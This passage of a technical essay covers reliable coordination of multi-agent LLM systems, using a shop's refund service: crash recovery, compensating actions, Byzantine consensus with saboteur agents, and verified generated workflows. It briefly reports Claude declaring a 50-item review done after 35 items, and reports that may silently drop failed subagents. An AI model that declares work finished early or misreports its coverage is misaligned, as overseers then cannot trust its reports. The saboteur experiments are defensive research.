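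*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) points out that this relies on the rerun taking the same path as the original, but language models are not deterministic. A Verifier that approved a photo before the crash might reject it afterwards. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes logging every model output and every tool's response, as these engines already do with the results of ordinary steps. The restarted workflow then reads "approved" from the log instead of calling the model again.

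If the crash came before the layer had logged the Verifier's answer, the layer has to query the Verifier again and may get a different answer. This does no harm as long as nothing has acted on the first answer. But an agent may have used tools while working on the answer, for example to book a courier. The layer therefore has to log each tool call separately, including calls that have started but not finished.

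The payment gate can safely repeat an unfinished call because of its idempotency key. If a courier's booking service doesn't support keys, the layer has to find out whether a call took effect before repeating it. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that an error message doesn't show this, because a service can create the booking and then fail while sending its reply. *Agent libOS* (2026) blocks automatic repetition in such cases until a further check, such as a search of the courier's bookings, supplies enough evidence.

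The layer should save each deadline as a time of day rather than a countdown. If it crashes at 10:30 and restarts at 12:30, it can escalate every request that was due at 11:00. Those requests will still be an hour and a half overdue, so the progress rule depends on the machine that enforces it staying up.

A replacement agent also needs to know what its predecessor did. *Tracking State Footprints* suggests giving a fresh agent the record of the failed attempt, including any partial effects, instead of having it start over. Starting over is simpler for a Verifier that has only looked up a few records.

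### Undoing earlier steps

Sometimes a workflow changes things outside the shop and then can't finish. Suppose the shop books a courier, emails the customer a collection time, and then finds that the order doesn't qualify. Restoring the shop's database won't undo the booking or the email, because both exist outside it.

The usual solution is a saga, a long transaction divided into steps, each with its own compensating action. Here the layer would send the customer an apology and cancel the courier. It normally works backwards from the last completed step. If it began by deleting its record of the booking, it would lose the reference number it needs to cancel the courier.

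In a fixed workflow, a developer can write the compensating actions in the right order beforehand. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) notes that this becomes impractical when an agent chooses its steps as it goes, since the developer would have to anticipate every path. The developer can still define one compensating action per tool, and the layer reads the log for which tools the agent used and in which order.

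A compensating action can itself fail. For example, the courier may already be on the way or may not allow cancellations. Each compensating action therefore needs its own permissions, retry limit and default outcome. For the same reason, the shop should leave irreversible steps until last. If it pays a customer only after every other step has succeeded, it never has to ask for the money back because a later step failed.

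Few designs for long-running agents include any of this. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a mechanism for rolling back changes in only 27 of the 435 works it examined. Without one, a human who receives an escalated request gets a half-finished job and has to work out from the log which bookings, emails and payments already exist.

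## Reaching agreement when some agents sabotage it

The leases, receipts and logs all depend on one coordination layer that every agent has to accept. Sometimes nobody can run one. Suppose seven companies, including the shop, the courier and an insurer, have to agree on a resale price for a returned kettle. Each company's agent makes its own estimate. No company trusts another to collect the estimates and announce the result, and up to two of the agents may be saboteurs.

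### How many saboteurs a group can survive

The classical result applies to a network that is fully connected, so that every node can message every other directly, and synchronous, so that messages arrive within a known time and the nodes can work in rounds. The messages carry no signatures. Let $N$ be the number of nodes and $B$ the number of Byzantine ones, which may behave in any way. An algorithm that guarantees agreement among the honest nodes exists if and only if

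$$N \ge 3B + 1$$

Three nodes therefore can't reliably agree if one is a saboteur, even though the two honest nodes are a majority. Lamport and colleagues explain this with a commander who sends an order to two lieutenants. Loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that must be the order the commander sent.

Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 claims to have received "retreat". Lieutenant 1 can't tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders. Lieutenant 1 has to attack if Lieutenant 2 is lying, and so must attack in both cases. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who did receive "retreat" must retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants do different things.

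Agreement is also impossible in larger groups if a third of the generals are traitors. If an algorithm let $3B$ generals cope with $B$ traitors, three generals could each simulate a third of the group and so cope with one traitor, which is impossible.

Adding a fourth general solves the problem when there is one traitor. Each lieutenant tells the other two what order it received from the commander, then takes the majority of the three versions it has. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true versions and one false one. If the commander is the traitor and sends three different orders, all three lieutenants have the same three versions, so they make the same decision as long as they use the same rule.

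With more traitors, the lieutenants also have to relay what others relayed to them. For seven nodes and two saboteurs, sharing one estimate takes 156 messages, and sharing all seven takes 1,092. Every honest node then has the same list of estimates and can take its median. Ordinary code can send a thousand short messages with very little computation, but a thousand model calls would be excessive for estimating the price of a kettle.

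Unforgeable signatures remove the bound. Lieutenant 2 could no longer invent an order, and a commander who signed two different orders would be found out. The seven companies could then share their estimates reliably however many saboteurs there were, but the median would still be safe only if the honest estimates outnumbered the false ones.

Dolev, Lynch and colleagues (1985) note in *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* that exact agreement is impossible with even one faulty process if there is no limit on how slow a process or message can be. Slow model calls raise the same difficulty, so in practice the code sets a deadline and counts a late node as faulty.

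The bound means that a correct algorithm exists, but agreement is guaranteed only if the honest nodes run it. Seven well-meaning agents that don't run it may fail to agree.

### Typed messages without a rule for agreeing

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested groups of models that had no such algorithm. Each honest agent started with a random whole number from 0 to 50 and had no reason to prefer one number over another. In every round, it received the others' proposals and returned a JSON message with a number, a public justification and private notes. It then voted on whether to stop. Ordinary code delivered the messages and ended the game when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

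A run counted as valid agreement if all the honest agents held the same number and at least one of them had started with it. The table shows how often this happened in 600 runs without saboteurs.

| Runs | Valid agreement |
|---|---|
| All | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Groups of 4 | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16 | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, warned that saboteurs might be present | 59.1% |
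| Qwen3-14B, told that there were none | 75.4% |

Most failures were stalls, in which the agents ran out of rounds. In a further test, one to four saboteurs joined eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. Even one saboteur sharply reduced success, but the groups still rarely settled on a bad value. Groups with up to three saboteurs were within the classical bound.

The game was also easier than the classical problem because a saboteur had to send the same message to everyone. All the agents therefore saw the same numbers. If each had adopted the lowest number in the first round, every run without saboteurs would have reached valid agreement immediately.

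The prompt instead told agents to look at what most of the others were proposing and propose a value that would help. When everyone starts with a different number, no number is the most common, and the prompt had no rule for breaking ties. A schema can ensure that each proposal is a whole number between 0 and 50, but someone has to write a separate rule for which of 16 acceptable numbers the group should adopt.

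Larger groups may do worse partly because models are poor at counting votes, which ordinary code can do reliably for a group of any size. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) found that each model is less influenced by the majority as the group grows. Beyond a critical size, which is much larger for more capable models, the group can hardly coordinate. According to *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026), models recognise a strong majority in a list of any length, but they get worse at detecting a slight one as the list gets longer.

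### Dropping the highest and lowest values

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) use code to filter the numbers each model receives from the other agents. The code sorts the numbers and removes the $B$ lowest and the $B$ highest before the model sees them. The method goes back to Dolev and colleagues.

Suppose the seven companies' agents estimate the kettle's price, in dollars, as

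$$0,\; 10,\; 12,\; 13,\; 14,\; 15,\; 50$$

With $B = 2$, the code removes the two lowest estimates, 0 and 10, and the two highest, 15 and 50, which leaves 12, 13 and 14. If the saboteurs sent 0 and 50, the filter has also discarded two honest estimates. That is acceptable because the filter is meant to limit what saboteurs can do, which doesn't require identifying them.

Every number that remains lies between the lowest and the highest honest number. Suppose instead that a remaining number $x$ is lower than every honest number. The code removed $B$ numbers from the bottom, none of them higher than $x$, so those $B$ numbers and $x$ must all have come from saboteurs. But there are at most $B$ saboteurs, and each supplies one number, so this is impossible. The same argument works at the top. The only other requirement is that $N > 2B$, so that at least one number remains.

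Anand and Pappas tested the filter with 15 honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, and a growing number of saboteurs. They instructed the honest agents to move towards the bulk of the proposals. Without the filter, agreement became less common as saboteurs joined, and it often failed when their number was well below seven, the most that the classical bound allows for 15 honest agents. With six saboteurs, no unfiltered group agreed, whether it had 10, 20 or 30 rounds. With the filter, agreement rose to about 100%.

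These saboteurs were easy to defeat because their prompts told them to push towards 0 or 50, the numbers that trimming removes, and did not mention the filter. This probably explains why the filter kept working even with more saboteurs than the theory allows.

The filter also helped when there were no saboteurs. In one such test, the code removed the six highest and six lowest numbers, and all ten runs reached agreement, compared with six of ten without the filter. Removing 12 of 15 numbers leaves only three similar ones, so the models had little left to disagree about. Some of the improvement in the other tests may have the same cause.

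The two experiments' success rates aren't directly comparable. Anand and Pappas counted a run as valid whenever the honest agents ended with the same number, even if none of them had started with it.

### Who chooses the next number

The proof about survivors covers only the values a model reads, but the group's decision depends on the model's answer. A model that reads 12, 13 and 14 can still answer 20. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) measured how eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters changed their stated confidence in a claim after reading another agent's stated confidence. The new confidence sometimes fell outside the range of the two original values, and sometimes the model moved away from the other agent's view.

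Code could reject any answer outside the range of the survivors. The result would then always be within the honest range, but the agents might still never agree. Suppose the honest estimates are 10, 12, 13, 14 and 15, with Agent X holding 10 and Agent Y holding 15. Both saboteurs send 10 to X and 15 to Y.

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| All seven numbers | 10, 10, 10, 12, 13, 14, 15 | 10, 12, 13, 14, 15, 15, 15 |
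| After trimming | 10, 12, 13 | 13, 14, 15 |
| A model's possible choice | 10 | 15 |
| Result of the fixed rule | 11.5 | 14 |

If models choose, X can stay at 10 and Y at 15 in this round and every later one. The fixed rule in the last row comes from Dolev and colleagues. After trimming, each agent averages the lowest remaining number and every $B$th number after it. X averages 10 and 13, and the gap between X and Y falls from 5 to 2.5.

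Dolev and colleagues proved that if $N \ge 3B+1$ and all honest agents use this rule, the spread of their numbers at least halves in each round, whatever the saboteurs send. Estimates that start \$50 apart are less than \$1 apart after six rounds. The companies may still have to accept a small difference, because rounding to whole dollars doesn't always remove it. For example, \$12.40 and \$12.60 round to \$12 and \$13.

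The theorem therefore covers agents whose next number comes from a fixed calculation. In the experiment by Anand and Pappas, a model chose the next number, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the success rate of about 100%, which was measured for one model against one kind of saboteur. A designer who wants the guarantee has to let code calculate every update, so the models have nothing to do after the first round. The seven companies should have their models estimate the price once and then use code to reach agreement.

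Even then, saboteurs can influence the result by staying within the honest range. Suppose the honest estimates vary more widely, at 5, 8, 20, 35 and 40, and both saboteurs send 5 to everyone. Trimming leaves 5, 8 and 20, so the middle value is 8, whereas the middle honest estimate is 20. The proof doesn't rule this out, because an honest agent proposed 8. The guarantee is therefore most useful when honest agents already roughly agree.

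Trimming also needs values that code can sort. It can't remove the highest and lowest of seven written opinions about a photo.

### Tests on stronger models

Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters are far weaker than the best models of 2026. Nobody appears to have repeated these number games on a leading model with saboteurs present, but two studies of GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, come close to doing so.

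In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026), 36 agents, none of them saboteurs, chose between red and blue. No agent earned anything unless all 36 chose the same colour, but half would earn more if everyone chose red and half if everyone chose blue. Each agent could see only its neighbours' choices.

GPT-5.6-sol reached agreement in 129 of 180 games. Six older open models did so in 165 of 2,160, though under a different mix of conditions. A better model helps, but how the agents are connected still matters. When agents could message their neighbours, GPT-5.6-sol agreed in all 60 games on two types of network. On a third type, made up of nine tight groups of four with few links between them, it agreed in 18 of 30 games with messages and in none without. Agents that follow their neighbours can get stuck when each group settles on its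 own colour.

The other study did include saboteurs. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, four honest GPT-5.6-sol agents discussed competition mathematics problems with three saboteurs, which repeated a weaker model's answers and claimed complete confidence in them. The researchers compared two ways of deciding whom to trust:

- When the agents relied on each other's stated confidence, the majority of the honest agents ended up with the right answer on 10.0% of the problems.
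- When each agent scored the others' answers itself and ignored up to three that scored below its own, the figure was 93.3%.

An agent clearly should not rate its own reliability. But even the better method of discussion did slightly worse than no discussion. All four honest agents had the right answer to every problem before the discussion began, so a program that counted the seven agents' first answers would have found four correct votes each time and scored 100%.

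Discussion can help agents that have more room to improve. The scoring method raised the average accuracy of small open models on a full set of 500 mathematics problems from about 56% to 62%. The study tested only one kind of saboteur, and it warns that an overconfident agent may score correct answers low and discard them.

When agents discuss an answer, the system needs a rule for when to stop. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three agents first answer 17, 17 and 13, then change to 13, 17 and 13 after reading each other's reasoning. The correct answer is 13, so a program that stopped at the first majority would have committed the wrong answer. In the paper's system, code commits an answer only when it meets explicit conditions, such as how many agents must support it and how long it must remain stable. However, the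 system's guarantees assume that a failed agent goes silent and never lies, so they don't cover sabotage.

### When honest agents make the same mistake

The bound is useful only if the designer can put a limit on $B$. That is hard when the nodes are copies of one model, because copies can fail on the same inputs. A doctored photo that fools one of seven Verifiers may fool them all, and the bound allows only two faulty nodes out of seven.

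*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) proves that adding more copies of the same model can't eliminate this risk. If some shared cause makes enough copies approve the same bad action, the chance of a bad approval is at least the chance of that cause, however many copies there are.

A formula in *Odds Law* (2026) gives a sense of how much correlated votes are worth. If the correlation between any two voters' errors is $\gamma$, then $n$ voters produce a vote share about as steady as

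$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

independent voters would. At a correlation of 0.1, seven voters are worth about four, and a thousand are worth about ten.

Different models often make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting could not identify which one.

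Buying models from several companies may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judge other models' answers and found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that combining models improves accuracy only to the extent that their errors differ. The shop would have to measure how much its models' errors differ on photos for which it already knows the correct answers.

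### Agreeing on something false

Even perfect agreement is not, by itself, evidence of truth. He and Yu describe a run in which every node signs its messages, follows the protocol and reaches the same wrong decision. They argue more generally that a rule based only on who voted for what must treat identical votes identically, so it can't distinguish a true claim from a false one if both could receive the same votes.

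Traditional agreement protocols do not guarantee that an agreed command is safe. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a well-formed command to delete a system's only usable backup, which the protocol will make sure every machine carries out.

Discussion can also create a false consensus. Dhayalkar used the measured behaviour of the eight models to simulate populations of up to 10,000 agents. With four of the models, the population became confident in false claims because each exchange raised the agents' confidence slightly and these increases added up. The shape of the network made almost no difference, unlike in the games with red and blue. The result shows how a group can become certain without learning anything, but it is weak evidence about leading models because the models were small and the populations were simulated.

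Trimming has the same limitation. If all five honest agents consult the same outdated price list, their estimates will all be too high, and trimming will keep the result within the range of those estimates.

He and Yu conclude that guaranteeing correctness requires something besides votes, such as a trusted check, independent evidence or a known limit on how often agents are wrong at the same time. For refunds, the receipt from the order database serves this purpose. For the price of a used kettle, the closest equivalent is an offer from a buyer.

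## Fixed pipelines, model-chosen steps and workflows written by a model

The refund service itself has a single owner, so its agents don't have to vote. The shop can run its own coordination layer, but it still has to decide how that layer picks the next step. There are four main ways:

| Way of choosing | Who decides the next step | In the refund service |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline | Developers, before any request arrives | Code calls Intake, the Verifier and the Payer in that order |
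| State machine with model-picked moves | A model, from a list that code supplies | Until the order is verified, a model may look it up, question the customer or escalate, but not pay |
| Model-run loop | A model, after each result | A manager agent calls whichever agent or tool it thinks will help |
| Generated workflow | A model, which writes a program that code then runs | A model reads the request and writes out the steps, and code carries them out |

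A fixed pipeline can branch and loop. Microsoft's *Conductor* is an open-source tool in which developers list the agents and the conditions for moving between them in a configuration file. In one example, an agent drafts a design and a second agent reviews it. The draft goes back to the first agent until the reviewer sets a field called `approved` to true. Code tests this condition without calling a model, but the value of `approved` is a model's judgement.

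### Picking a move from a list

*SHERPA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lets a model choose the moves in a state machine. After each action, code works out which moves the current state allows and removes any whose guard condition (a test attached to the move) fails. The model reads a description of the state, the recent history and the remaining moves, then returns its choice as JSON. If only one move remains, code takes it without calling the model.

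One of their state machines answers questions about the objects in a picture, such as "How many metal objects would there be if you didn't include spheres?" A model classifies this as a counting question and lists the matching objects, and code then counts them.

The researchers tested five models on three tasks: writing short functions, naming the classes in a software design, and answering picture questions. The state machine beat a direct prompt in 12 of the 15 combinations, tied in one and lost in two, both with GPT-4o. Averaged over all five models, the gains on the three tasks were about 2.4, 6.6 and 1.1 percentage points, respectively. The paper gives 3.25 and 2.56 for the first and third tasks, but those averages leave out the models that didn't improve. The models are old. The direct prompt used a single call, so some of the gain probably came from the state machine's extra work,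 such as testing the generated functions.

For the picture questions, Chen and colleagues also compared a machine that let the model choose among several operations with one that fixed their order. Fixing the order reduced the number of model calls but improved accuracy only for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B, the two strongest models on this task.

A model that picks its next move from a list can't make any other move. Suppose the payment tool runs only during one move, which starts from the state VERIFIED, and code enters VERIFIED only with a receipt from the order database. Then Invariant 1 holds whatever the model picks. But SHERPA also allows a guard condition to call a language model, and the safety of a payment behind such a guard would depend on that model answering correctly.

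The list doesn't ensure that a run ends, because a model could alternate forever between questioning the customer and looking up the order. Chen and colleagues stopped each run after ten moves.

### Translating COBOL with and without a fixed order

*Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*, by Lwin and Kumar, is the most direct comparison of a fixed pipeline with a model-run loop. COBOL is an old language that banks and governments still use. In the study, an agent translated COBOL programs from a standard test suite into Python. The programs averaged about 1,200 lines.

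Both versions used the same models, prompts and tools. In the fixed pipeline, code applied the model's edits, validated the result and tested it, always in the same order. In the other version, the model directed these steps itself and decided how to repair failures.

Each cell below gives the fixed pipeline's score first and the model-run loop's second.

| Model | Accuracy | Success rate | Accuracy in the worst tenth of runs |
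|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.966 / 0.964 | 0.902 / 0.918 | 0.953 / 0.949 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.969 / 0.964 | 0.910 / 0.937 | 0.956 / 0.951 |
| Grok-Code-Fast-1 | 0.961 / 0.958 | 0.872 / 0.906 | 0.943 / 0.934 |

Accuracy is the average share of tests on which the translation's output matched the original's. The success rate is the share of runs in which the translation ran without errors and passed every test. The fixed pipeline's accuracy was higher by 0.002 to 0.005, and it did slightly better in the worst runs, but the model-run loop's success rate was higher by 0.016 to 0.034.

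These results are compatible because the loop failed less often but its failures were worse. A successful translation has an accuracy of 1. If $A$ is the average accuracy, $S$ the success rate and $x$ the average accuracy of the failed translations, then $A = S + (1-S)x$, so

$$x = \frac{A-S}{1-S}$$

The calculation gives a higher value with the fixed pipeline than with the loop for all three models: 0.70 against 0.55 for Grok, 0.65 against 0.56 for Claude, and 0.66 against 0.43 for GPT. It assumes that both averages cover the same runs.

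For a company that can use a translation only if it passes every test, the success rate matters most, and it was higher with the model-run loop for all three models. The paper's abstract mentions the accuracy and the worst cases but not this result. Lwin and Kumar report no significance tests and don't state how many times they repeated each translation, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

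The difference in cost is much clearer. For complex groups of programs, the loop often used 1.75 to 2.25 million tokens per successful translation, compared with roughly 400,000 to 700,000 for the fixed pipeline. In the most expensive group, a successful translation cost over \$140 with the loop and about \$40 with the fixed pipeline.

A company could therefore run the fixed pipeline first and give the loop only the programs that fail their tests. Lwin and Kumar recommend studying such mixtures but didn't test one. Running the fixed pipeline again might get few of the failed programs to pass. Accuracy in the worst tenth of runs was only slightly below the average, which suggests that results differed mainly between programs rather than between runs of the same program.

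The study used a single agent, so it doesn't settle how a team of agents should coordinate when they can misread messages or have to wait for each other. COBOL translation also has known stages and tests that define a correct answer. The researchers acknowledge that this may favour the fixed pipeline and that open-ended work may favour the loop. The experiment changed only who chose the next step, so it doesn't show who should make the final decision on an irreversible action such as a payment.

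### When more model calls are worth paying for

Fixed pipelines can waste money too. In *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?*, Leins, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) compared three fixed schemes with a single model call. In the first, the model criticised and revised its own answer. In the second, it wrote three answers and selected the best. In the third, two copies of the model debated, and another call judged the debate.

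The test covered five open models and 200 problems each from programming contests, chess puzzles and mathematics competitions. Averaged over the models, the schemes beat a single call with a tuned prompt by at most 4.6 percentage points on any of the three sets. They used about two to four times as many tokens as a single call with no added prompt, and did not appear to help more on harder problems.

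The benefit of a scheme depended strongly on the model. Leins and colleagues tuned all the prompts on DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the five models, so some of this variation may reflect how well those prompts suited the other four.

Prompts can matter far more than the arrangement of calls. In one example, automatic tuning raised the accuracy of a single-call programming prompt from 20% to 82% on the problems used for selection. The new prompt told the model how the program would receive its input and what form the output should take. If a study tunes one design's prompts more carefully than another's, that design could easily appear better because of its prompts. Leins and colleagues therefore gave every method the same maximum tuning budget. The COBOL study used identical prompts for both versions, though they may not suit both equally well.

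Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Compiled AI*, try to remove most of the calls. A model writes the code for a workflow once, and the code then handles every later transaction. In their test on calling functions from plain-language requests, writing the code took 9,600 tokens. Handling a request directly with a model took 552 tokens each time, while the finished code used none. The two approaches cost the same after

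$$n^* = \frac{\text{tokens to write the code}}{\text{tokens saved per transaction}} = \frac{9{,}600}{552-0} \approx 17.4$$

transactions. After 17 transactions, the direct approach has used 9,384 tokens, and the eighteenth takes it past 9,600. After 1,000 transactions it has used about 57 times as many.

The break-even point comes later if the finished workflow still needs a model. Suppose the refund service's code replaced most of the work but still sent each customer's photo to a model, using 400 tokens each time. The code would save 152 tokens per request and break even after about 63 requests. This calculation leaves out the time people spend specifying the workflow and preparing examples with known answers.

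Those examples were necessary. In 16 of the 400 tasks, the model wrote code that ran without errors but gave wrong answers, and only a comparison with the correct outputs revealed this.

Code without a model extracted 20.3% of the key invoice fields correctly, because invoice layouts vary between suppliers. Code that called a model only for extraction got 80.0% right, the same as a direct model call. Trooskens and colleagues conclude that code should run the process when its steps are known, and that agents suit tasks whose steps still have to be discovered.

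### Workflows written for one request

A model can also write a workflow after a request arrives, so developers do not need to know the steps in advance. The guarantees then depend on what the surrounding code checks before and during the run.

ZipperGen, the system that derives each agent's program from a global workflow, has a planner for this purpose. A model receives the inputs, a list of workers, and the actions they can take, and writes a workflow. By default the steps must follow one another without branches or loops, but a developer can allow both. Code checks the syntax and types and sends any errors back to the model. ZipperGen then derives the local programs the same way it would for a workflow written by a human, so the generated version can't deadlock either.

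Bollig and colleagues tested the planner on a small arithmetic problem, $(2-4)(2+3) + 3/(3-x)$, with $x$ equal to 2 or 3. When $x = 3$, the fraction divides by zero, and the instructions defined the whole expression as 0. GPT-4.1 wrote a valid workflow on the first attempt in all ten runs, but only six gave the right answer. The other four treated only the fraction as 0 and returned −10. GPT-4o mini and two small Qwen models produced no valid workflow in eight attempts per run. Newer models would probably do better, but the checks would still accept a well-formed workflow that computes the wrong result.

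Normally, the program around an agent builds each new prompt by adding the latest result to the history. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the model more control. In self-programmed execution, the model writes a program that calls tools, decides which parts of the history to keep and calls the model again, and the surrounding software only runs that program.

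O'Connor proved that a model in this position can set up any orchestration policy that a computer can carry out, including one that always verifies an order before paying and one that never does. The user still controls only the first program and the functions that the model may use. Nothing the model writes can pay a customer unless a payment function is available, and any such function needs the gate behind it.

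SPELL, the language O'Connor designed for this, also stops a new program from rerunning the tool calls it inherits from the previous one. Each program usually contains the text of the one before it, but only the last expression can have outside effects, so the earlier calls do nothing. The model can still write a second payment as a new instruction.

With GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting, this approach solved 40 of 80 command-line tasks, compared with 43 for OpenAI's Codex CLI, at about half the cost. On a benchmark of everyday app tasks, at a medium setting, it did much worse, scoring 42.1% against 63.2%. The models could now coordinate other agents but seldom did. When O'Connor gave them games that required several agents to work asynchronously, GPT-5.4 ran 9 of 24 correctly and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol ran 22.

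Commercial products have adopted a milder version. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, Claude can write a JavaScript program that starts subagents and processes their results. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes programs that run tens to hundreds of subagents in parallel. According to Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026), one reason for moving the plan into code is that Claude may otherwise declare a job done too early, for example after 35 of the 50 items in a security review.

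A loop in code will reach all 50 items, but some of the reviews may fail. According to Anthropic's documentation, when a subagent in a batch fails, the program receives an empty value in place of its result, and the sample program discards these empty values. A report could therefore cover 48 items without mentioning the other two, unless the program counts the failures.

Several controls are outside the generated program. The user's permission rules apply to the subagents' tool calls, and the runtime limits how many agents a run can start. If the program specifies a schema for a subagent's answer, the runtime checks the answer against it and allows up to five attempts. Depending on the settings, the user can also read the program before it starts.

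If a subagent stalls, the runtime restarts it from the same prompt without a record of the first attempt, but any files it changed stay changed. If a subagent fails and the user relaunches the program, the runtime repeats that subagent and every one that started after it, even those that had finished. A subagent that had already refunded a customer could issue the refund again. Invariant 2 would then depend on the shop's gate and idempotency keys.

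Anthropic's developer platform offers a narrower option, in which Claude writes code that calls a developer's tools. The platform pauses at each of these calls and returns the call to the developer's software, where the shop can put its gate.

Agora, a protocol that researchers at the University of Oxford and elsewhere proposed in 2024, applied a similar idea to agents with different owners. Two agents start by writing to each other in natural language. If they keep exchanging the same kind of message, they negotiate a written protocol for it, and each has a model write code that follows the protocol. They refer to the protocol by its hash, so both can confirm they have the same text. The code then handles later messages of that kind without a model, and the agents can return to natural language when a message doesn't fit the protocol.

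The hash doesn't show that both agents interpret the text the same way. The shop's code might treat "collected" as meaning that the courier has the kettle, while the courier's code sends "collected" when a driver sets out. Because each agent writes its own half, the two programs can also deadlock, each waiting for the other. Deriving both programs from one global workflow would prevent the deadlock.

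### A workflow that forgets the Verifier

Suppose the shop uses a planner, and a customer writes that the kettle on order 5512 arrived broken. The planner produces this workflow:

1. Intake sends the order number and the amount to the Payer.
2. The Payer requests the refund.
3. The Payer sends the result to Intake, which writes to the customer.

Every message has a sender and a receiver, the types match, and no agent can get stuck, but the Verifier never appears. The gate will so block the payment, and the customer will wait until the request ends as ESCALATED, even though the order may have qualified.

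To avoid the wasted run, code should also check the workflow against a short list of required steps before running it, and the planner should not be able to edit that list.

To check a workflow that runs one step at a time, code treats it as a graph, with an arrow from each step to every step that can follow it. The code deletes all the verification steps and looks for a route from the start to a payment. If one remains, the workflow can pay without verifying. This also catches a workflow that verifies only orders above \$20, because the route for cheaper orders remains. The search may reject a sound workflow if the remaining route depends on conditions that can never occur together, but the planner can then rewrite the workflow.

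When agents work in parallel, as they can in ZipperGen, the check must confirm that the payment waits for a message the Verifier sends after finishing, because the order of steps in the text doesn't guarantee the order in which they run.

The workflow also has to verify the right thing. It could check order 5512 and pay for order 5513, or ask the Verifier and pay whatever the answer. *Soteria* (2026) includes rules for a retail agent that cover the first problem. For instance, the agent must retrieve the details of the same order before making any change to it. In similar notation, the refund service needs

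$$\forall c{:}\,\text{pay}\;\;\exists c'{:}\,\text{verify}\;\bigl(c' \prec c \;\wedge\; \text{order}(c')=\text{order}(c) \;\wedge\; \text{result}(c')=\text{qualifies}\bigr)$$

Before each payment, a verification step must have found that the same order qualifies. Before the run, code can check that the workflow passes the same order number to both steps and pays only on the branch where the order qualifies. The verification result is known only during the run, so the gate has to check it then.

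Some requirements are hard to check in code. *trajectory-judge* (2026) gives a refund agent eight rules. Code can easily test that the refund equals the amount the eligibility check authorised, but it is much harder to test the last rule, that the agent tells the customer only what its observations support.

Checks of this kind are fast enough to run on every generated workflow. *Agentproof* (2026) checks workflow graphs from four popular frameworks for problems such as dead ends and missing human approvals. Both were common in a set of 18 workflows, and checking graphs of up to 5,000 steps took under a second.

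A check can flag a workflow that is correct. *PolicyGuide* (2026) generates customer-service workflows from written policies and checks that a step authorises every action that changes something. Across airline, retail and telecom workflows with 389 steps in total, the check raised one alert, because no step authorised the tool for switching off a customer's roaming. The policy allows agents to switch roaming on but not off, so the workflow correctly had no such step. The researchers learned this by reading the policy, and they also compared each workflow with its policy by hand.

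*Lean4Agent* (2026) proves properties of workflows by assuming that a model does what its instruction says whenever the step's preconditions hold. This assumption helps to find mismatches between steps, such as a step that reads a summary no earlier step produced. But it would also allow a proof to infer "the order is verified" from "the Verifier ran", which does not follow if the Verifier's report can be false.

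Models can also lose a requirement while turning a specification into code. *Compiled AI* illustrates its method with a workflow that decides whether insurance will cover a drug. A model extracts the patient's body mass index from medical notes, and the specification requires it to be between 10 and 100. The code printed beside the specification checks the range of only one value, a blood-sugar reading that the decision doesn't use. The body mass index check may be inside the extraction step, which the paper doesn't print. If it isn't there, a misread body mass index could decide a patient's coverage.

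### Cases nobody foresaw

The usual objection to fixed workflows is that developers can't anticipate every case. Anthropic similarly argues that a workflow written in advance tends to be generic because it has to work for all edge cases, whereas Claude can write one for the task at hand. The COBOL results partly support the objection, since the model-run loop got more programs entirely right even though the stages of the work were well known.

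Suppose someone received a kettle as a gift, has no order number and wants the refund on their own card. The fixed pipeline has no step for this. Microsoft concedes that a model should choose the next step when the structure of a task has to change based on what is found along the way, but says that branches and loops cover more cases than people expect. The shop could add a branch for gifts, but it can't add one in advance for every unusual request.

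If no branch fits, the simplest response is to escalate the request to a human, and nothing unsafe happens. This works well if unusual requests are rare, but if they make up a fifth of the 300 requests after a holiday sale, the shop's staff have 60 cases to work through.

The shop could first try a bounded free step. A model would get five minutes and at most ten tool calls to work on the request, using the tools in any order. It could search the orders and draft a question for the customer, but it couldn't use the payment tool. The step would have to end with one of three proposals: a matching order, a question or an escalation. If the model found the gift's order, the request would return to the normal workflow and go through the Verifier and the gate like any other. Both invariants would still hold, and the time limit would keep the step within the progress rule.

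In a free step, the model can still do harm with the tools it has. It might tell the recipient what the giver paid, or give a stranger someone's address. The shop should limit what each search returns, because rules about payments would not prevent these disclosures.

Neither reply helps when an unusual case looks normal. Suppose a customer asks for a refund because the kettle caught fire and burned their hand. The order qualifies, so the pipeline pays \$40 and closes the request. No step fails, so nothing triggers an escalation, and the shop keeps selling the kettle. A model running the whole conversation might have alerted someone to the danger.

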